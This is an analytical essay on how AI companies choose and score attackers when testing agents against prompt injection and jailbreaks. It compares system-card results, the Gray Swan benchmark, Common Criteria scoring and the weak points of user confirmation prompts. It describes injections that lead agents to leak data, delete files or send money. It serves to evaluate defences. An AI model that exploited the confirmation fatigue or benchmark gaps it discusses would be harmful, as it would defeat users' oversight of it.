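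Asking the user to confirm an action works only if the user can tell what they are approving. In the shopping attack, Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click without saying which element or why. The coding agents showed their reasoning, but they based it on the false facts, so a user would probably think the maintainer had recommended the command. A better message would take its details from the action itself, such as the button's label or the recipient's full address. Even then, a user who does not know Alice's address might approve the wrong one. Willison, quoted by VentureBeat, thinks it is unfair to expect non-programmers to watch for suspicious actions.

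People who are often asked to confirm actions also learn to approve them without reading. Suppose an assistant asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 10,000 results from an attack. The user would see a harmful request about once every 200 days. Asking only before payments, outgoing mail and deletions would make each request more noticeable, but would not cover the attack described earlier that marks an important message as read.

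## Which attackers vendors test against, and how they choose

Before testing an agent, a vendor has to decide how capable an attacker the agent should withstand. Evaluators of smart cards and other conventional security products have long shared a scoring system for this, but AI companies have not agreed on one. Each company chooses its own attackers, number of tries and safeguards, so two companies can publish equally low attack success rates that mean quite different things.

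### Scoring an attack by what it demands

The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. Its evaluation manual scores an attack by how much time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the target, and opportunity to reach it the attacker needs. In the 2017 edition, an attack that takes a day or less scores 0 for time, one that takes up to a month scores 4, and one that takes more than six months scores 19. Scores for expertise range from 0 for a layman to 8 for several experts in different fields, with a single expert scoring 6.

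The total number of points determines the attack potential that the attack requires. A total of 0 to 9 counts as Basic, 10 to 13 as Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 as Moderate and 20 to 24 as High. In each evaluation, the evaluators test the product against one of these levels, and it fails if they find a working attack at that level or below.

The table applies the manual's scores to three invented campaigns against the mail assistant. In the first, someone runs a free scanner for an afternoon. In the second, an expert spends a month developing planted emails using their own account and trains an attacking model on rented computers. In the third, a novice also spends a month, running a finished adaptive tool, such as the one Franco used, on a computer powerful enough to run its attacking model.

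| What the attack demands | Possible scores | Afternoon with a scanner | Expert's month | Novice's month with an adaptive tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0–19 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise | 0–8 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0–11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opportunity | 0–10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0–9 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | | 0 | 14 | 8 |
| Level | | Basic | Moderate | Basic |

An evaluator might score some of these attacks differently. For example, the expert's campaign would drop to Enhanced-Basic if powerful computers counted as standard equipment. The novice's campaign would still be Basic, the same band as the afternoon with a scanner, even though adaptive attacks have broken several defences that stopped fixed ones. This is because the manual's scores measure what an attack requires of the person carrying it out, and a finished tool supplies most of the expertise. A vendor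 who borrowed this scale would therefore have to test with adaptive tools even to withstand only Basic attackers.

Opportunity scores 0 throughout because the attackers can practise on their own accounts for as long as they like. If the vendor suspended suspicious accounts so quickly that a campaign needed a hundred or more, an evaluator who treated each account as a separate copy of the product would score opportunity at 10. The expert's total would then rise to 24 (High) and the novice's to 18 (Moderate), although the model would be no harder to fool.

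*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, grades attackers instead of attacks. Its five classes range from an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 to a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with years to prepare and up to $1 billion. RAND devised the classes for the theft of model weights, the files that make up a trained model. The classes suit intruders who attack a company's servers better than they suit someone who sends the mail assistant a planted email.

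### What four companies test

Anthropic and OpenAI put their attack tests in the system cards they publish with new models. The table's entries for these two companies come from Anthropic's July 2026 card for Opus 5 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The entry for Google comes from *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, by its security engineer Gavish (2026), and the entry for Meta comes from VentureBeat's comparison of the four companies.

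| Company and target | Attacker | Surfaces | Tries | Safeguards | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5 | Shade, an adaptive tool | Coding, computer use | 200 per scenario | Off and on | Anthropic, with Gray Swan's tool |
| Anthropic, Opus 5 | Attacks by professional red-teamers | Browser | 10 per scenario | Off and on | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Opus 5 | 1,130 fixed attacks | Coding, computer use, tool use | 1, 10 and 15 | Off | Anthropic, with a set built by Gray Swan and others |
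| OpenAI, Astra | GPT-Red, an automated attacker | No breakdown | Rate per query | Not stated | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Astra | 1,810 fixed attacks | Coding, computer use, tool use | 1, 10 and 15 | On | Gray Swan |
| OpenAI, Astra | Fixed and multi-turn jailbreaks | Direct prompts to the model | Varies | Off | OpenAI |
| Google, Workspace apps | Variants of catalogued attacks | Gmail, Docs and others | Not stated | Off and on | Google |
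| Meta, LlamaFirewall | A public benchmark, AgentDojo | Simulated agent tasks | Not stated | Off and on | Meta |

Anthropic gives the most detail, including separate results for each surface. But some of its attackers were better prepared for Opus 5 than others. Shade learned to attack the computer-use test cases directly, whereas the coding version learned on earlier models before Anthropic used it on Opus 5. The low success rate in coding may therefore partly reflect how poorly attacks developed on one model work on another. Earlier cards also gave results from a live bug bounty, in which outsiders attacked the newest model for rewards. Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published the card, so the launch figures include no live attacks by outsiders.

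OpenAI relies heavily on GPT-Red, a model it trained to find prompt injections. It also uses this approach to train its other models to resist them, so a GPT-Red test may mostly show that a model has learned to resist GPT-Red. To address this problem in its jailbreak tests, OpenAI takes half of its fixed prompts from an attacking model that produced none of the training data, and it uses multi-turn attackers that were also new to Astra. OpenAI describes no such precaution for its GPT-Red injection test.

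The results give some reason for concern that part of Astra's improvement may apply only to attacks like GPT-Red's. GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, and 0.21% of the time against Astra, about an eighteenfold drop. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded within 15 tries in 27.0% of cases against Sol and 8.5% against Astra, only about a threefold drop. An improvement specific to attacks like GPT-Red's would produce such a gap, but the gap could also arise because the first rate counts single queries and the second counts success within 15 tries.

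Google describes its methods at length but publishes few numbers. According to Gavish, the company collects attacks from automated attackers, its own human testers, a bounty programme and public reports. It reproduces each new attack, removes duplicates and enters the rest in a catalogue. A program then generates variants, some for training the defences and some for testing them. Finally, Google simulates attacks on apps such as Gmail and Docs with and without the defence being tested.

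That comparison is a good way to find out what a defence contributes, but the test attacks are variants of the same catalogued attacks as the training examples. A good result would show that a defence recognizes new versions of known attacks. It would be little evidence of how the defence handles attacks missing from the catalogue. Google has also tested against stronger attackers. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes adaptive attacks that run continuously against successive versions of the model.

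Google released Gemini 4 Argon widely in October 2026. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that the model followed planted instructions in 0.7% of cases in Google's tests, but not who the attacker was, how many tries it had or which safeguards were on. Without those details the rate is hard to judge, because 0.7% would be excellent against a month-long adaptive campaign but unimpressive against prompts copied from an old forum post.

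In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi counts 14 pages in Google's model card and 217 in the accompanying safety report, but he often could not tell what the report's scores meant. He still rates the model's resistance to prompt injection as world class. He also objects that Google switches which older model it compares Argon with, so that Argon always comes out ahead. In the model card, Google states only that the red-team results met the thresholds required for launch.

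A rate for the model alone would also leave out much of what protects a Gemini user. No detector catches every injection, so Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes fixed rules outside the model that restrict which links the agent can open. A separate agent checks proposed actions and asks the user to confirm the most consequential ones. Google gives no figures there for how often attacks get through all the layers.

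Meta's published figure is for LlamaFirewall, a set of defences rather than a product. It combines the PromptGuard 2 filter and AlignmentCheck, both described earlier. According to VentureBeat, LlamaFirewall lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo's 97 tasks from 17.6% to 1.75%. AgentDojo is public, so anyone can repeat the test, but developers can also tune their defences to it. In tests by Choi and colleagues, AlignmentCheck let most of the falsified data through, which shows how much a defence's performance depends on the kind of attack.

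### One benchmark, two system cards

Anthropic and OpenAI both report results on a Gray Swan benchmark that tests indirect prompt injection. Sharing a benchmark should help with some of these problems, but the companies being compared helped develop the method. Gray Swan built the benchmark with the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several model developers. It follows on from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, and staff of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic were among that competition's organizers.

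For the version in the Opus 5 card, participants attacked frontier models in 28 new scenarios. They tried to make agents do something irreversible, such as leak private data, delete files or send money. The builders removed duplicate attacks and kept 1,130 that worked well across several models. The table shows how often an attacker with 15 tries would succeed at least once.

| Model | Success within 15 tries |
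|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic ran its own models without additional safeguards. The results for other companies' models come from their public services, which may have had safeguards on. That difference could only have helped the competitors, so it does not explain Anthropic's lead. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, a higher success rate than attackers achieved against Opus 5 with 15 attempts.

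The test has only 28 scenarios, which limits what can be concluded from the ranking. The rate is an average over scenarios, so the 2.0% could come from one scenario in which the attacker succeeds about 56% of the time and 27 in which it never does. Muse Spark and Sol differ by 3.5 percentage points, the equivalent of one scenario, so a slightly different selection could reverse their order. The gap between Opus 5 and Sol is equivalent to five scenarios, so it is much less likely to depend on which ones were selected.

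The attacks are also fixed. Each scenario has about 40 on average, and nobody revises them when a new model resists them all. Anthropic warns that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is not comparable with the others because participants developed attacks against that model. A model released later has an advantage because nobody wrote the attacks with it in mind. Its developer may also have trained it on similar attacks. Anthropic states that the environments in its browser test never appear in training, but it does not say the same of this benchmark.

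Like its predecessor, the benchmark therefore simulates an attacker who sends experts' attacks unchanged. Few real attackers have such a collection of attacks today, but anyone could use it if it leaked.

OpenAI used a larger edition, with 1,810 attacks from two rounds of the competition. Astra's 8.5% attack success rate can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%, because Astra had its safeguards on, Opus 5 did not, and the attacks were different. The larger set was probably harder, since the rate for Sol was 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's. Attacks succeeded a tenth as often against Opus 5 as against Sol in Anthropic's card, and almost a third as often against Astra as against Sol in OpenAI's. This comparison still favors Opus 5, although the two companies may have tested different versions of Sol or used different settings.

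How models rank can depend on the attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's test, GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. These differences are small, but the order is reversed on Gray Swan's benchmark, which uses attacks written by people. Luna was by far the easiest to attack there, failing more than twice as often as Sol.

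### VentureBeat's comparisons against the cards

VentureBeat has published several comparisons of what AI companies disclose, and buyers may still use them. The spring 2026 comparison was right that no two companies reported the same measure. Its browser rates for Opus 4.8 match the May system card, but the 0.5% rate with safeguards is out of date, since the July card lists 0.08%.

The rest of that comparison is now out of date. VentureBeat criticized OpenAI for testing only known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and services such as email. OpenAI has since dropped that test, which recent models nearly always passed, and Astra's card has the GPT-Red and Gray Swan results instead. Google had no injection figure in the comparison but now has the 0.7% for Argon. VentureBeat also wrote that Meta had published no card for a closed model. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*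 examines a Safety & Preparedness Report that Meta published for Muse Spark, so the claim was either wrong or soon out of date.

VentureBeat pointed out in an earlier comparison that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 did not show how resistance declines under repeated attack. The testing company Promptfoo had found that jailbreaks of that model succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% in longer conversations. OpenAI now reports this decline also, showing for Astra how often the model withstands all *n* attempts as *n* increases.

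Some of the errors are in the numbers. Besides the misattributed Opus 4.5 results discussed earlier, VentureBeat gives a single-attempt rate of 21.9% for GPT-5.1, while the chart Willison transcribed gives 12.6%. The article does not explain the difference.

VentureBeat's advice to buyers has held up better than its tables. VentureBeat recommends asking vendors for a separate rate for each surface, with and without safeguards, and for a description of the attacker. But its claim that adversaries "do not submit known payloads" is too strong. People still trade jailbreaks from 2023, and much of the traffic honeypots record is simple, repeated requests. A vendor that skipped testing against known attacks because of this claim could miss the ones its product is most likely to face.

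### Reasons the companies give, and reasons they probably have

Companies seldom explain their choice of attacker in one place, but they give some reasons in passing. Anthropic uses the deliberately permissive adaptive tests described earlier mainly because fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. It acknowledges that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they attack, and that every further attempt increases their risk of detection.

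Gavish writes that Google follows social media, blogs and the press for newly disclosed attacks and reproduces them to make sure its products are not affected. OpenAI tests each new model with jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. Both companies thus test against people who copy known attacks, as well as against stronger attackers.

Anthropic considers prompt injection especially dangerous when an agent can both read private data and act for its user. It also points out that one text planted on a public page can affect every agent that reads it, so an attacker does not need to choose a victim. These possible harms may explain why Anthropic tests coding, computer use and browser use separately, but it does not say so.

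Google DeepMind (2025) justifies automating attacks by saying that searching for weaknesses manually is slow and inefficient, especially when models change rapidly. Anthropic likes the new Gray Swan benchmark partly because it needs fewer attempts to distinguish between models, which presumably also makes it cheaper to run. The companies don't publish what their tests cost, so outsiders can't tell how often they chose an attacker only because it was cheaper.

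Automated tests are also easier to repeat, so they suit the comparisons between versions described earlier. Google uses the same test emails and documents each time, whereas human attackers learn between rounds, get bored and move to other projects.

Comparison with competitors clearly influences the choice. The benchmark that Anthropic retired, for example, no longer separated Claude models from each other or from competing models. Companies probably also prefer benchmarks on which they do well, though this is an inference. Anthropic's card shows Opus 5 ahead of every competitor, and OpenAI's shows Astra well ahead of OpenAI's previous model. A buyer cannot know whether either company ran other comparisons and left them out. But Anthropic has also published unflattering results, including that Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 in coding.

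Customers and laws may influence the choice of attacker more in future. VentureBeat advises buyers to require an adaptive attacker in their contracts. Anthropic says its framework for complying with California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models covers systemic risks. Google takes part in a voluntary US government programme for pre-release access to models, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). None of the companies attributes its choice of prompt-injection attacker to a law or a customer.

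### Novices and well-resourced groups in the safety frameworks

For the most serious kinds of misuse, some companies describe the attackers they want to stop. Anthropic's framework for catastrophic risks has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having crossed only the first threshold, so its added protections include real-time filters, a bounty for jailbreaks and ways to respond quickly to new jailbreaks.

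These definitions describe a person's skill in science but not their skill at jailbreaking. A biology graduate who has never attacked an AI system could copy a jailbreak from a forum or run an adaptive tool, so a company that wants to stop novices has to test its safeguards against both. The well-resourced team in the second threshold could hire someone to spend months on a private jailbreak. Testing the safeguards against that team would require attackers with similar time and money.

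OpenAI defines Critical, its highest cybersecurity level, by what a model can do. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach it. The description doesn't specify an attacker, and doing so would add little, because such a model would supply the expert skill that a novice lacks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability levels.

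A company can also limit who can attack. Help Net Security reports that Google first gave Argon to selected defenders, and released a version without cyber guardrails only to them and its own teams. An anonymous person with a copied jailbreak could not reach that version. Someone who stole a defender's account could use it without a jailbreak, so account security matters more for this version than the model's refusals.

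Ordinary prompt injection has no comparable threshold. Anthropic publishes success rates for it but names no rate that would have stopped the release of Opus 5. VentureBeat found that Google's framework report on Gemini 3 covered red teaming in several risk areas but not prompt injection. The developer of a mail assistant can therefore learn from these frameworks whom a model should not help to build a weapon, but must decide alone which attackers the assistant should withstand.

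### Testing the common attacker first or the strongest

The best argument for starting with common attackers is that they are numerous and cost little to imitate. If a copied attack works, the vendor has found a problem that anyone could exploit, and has no reason to pay experts before fixing it. VentureBeat contrasts a phishing campaign that reaches millions of people once each with a state that tries thousands of variations on one target.

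Whether a copied attack or an expert does more damage depends on what the assistant can do for its users. Suppose criminals send a copied injection to 100,000 users of the mail assistant and it works 0.1% of the time, giving them 100 victims. An expert attacks ten chosen people and succeeds with five. The copied attack does more damage if each victim loses the contents of one email, but the expert probably does more if those five victims can authorize large payments.

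The case for testing against the strongest plausible attacker is that people without expertise can later copy an expert's attack. In the table above, the expert's month of work scores 14, mostly for expertise and for the time and equipment needed to find an attack that works. If the expert posts the finished email online, someone else can send it in a minute, and that person's score is 0. A vendor that tests only against attacks already in circulation will learn about this one no earlier than criminals do.

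OpenAI's experience with Atlas supports this argument. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025), OpenAI's internal testing found a new class of injections, and the company then retrained the model and strengthened the safeguards. Testing only against published attacks could not have revealed this class, because nobody had published it. It is unclear how long outsiders would have taken to find it.

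Strong attackers are slow, however, and AI products change quickly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the card for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 13 August 2026 and the one for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 2 September. A month-long campaign that began with the first model would have finished after the second replaced it. Some of the attacks would probably still work, but to find out, the vendor would have to rerun them as a fixed set.

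The results for the GPT-5.6 models suggest that an AI agent can withstand a sophisticated attacker and still be vulnerable to simpler attacks. Luna did best of the three models against GPT-Red, a sophisticated attacker that only OpenAI can run, but a fixed set of attacks then succeeded against Luna within 15 tries 43.9% of the time. An attacker that learns from rewards tends to develop the approaches that earn them, and it may never try older attacks that would have worked. The Common Criteria, by contrast, uses roughly cumulative levels, so a product that resists High attacks should also resist Basic ones.

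A vendor therefore needs both kinds of test. Known attacks are easy enough to run after every change to the model, the prompt or the safeguards. Skilled people and adaptive tools can test less often and concentrate on the actions that would do the most harm, such as payments and outgoing mail. The vendor can then add each attack they find to the known attacks it runs routinely, as happens with Google's catalogue and OpenAI's old jailbreaks.

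The order matters most before a first release, when a small company may be able to afford only one of the two tests. If the mail assistant can only summarize and draft, the company can reasonably start with known attacks, because the likely damage is limited and it can bring in stronger attackers later. If the assistant can send contracts or pay invoices without asking, one successful attack by a skilled attacker could cost more than the stronger test would have. A company that can't afford that test could release the assistant without those permissions and add them once testers have seriously tried to abuse them.
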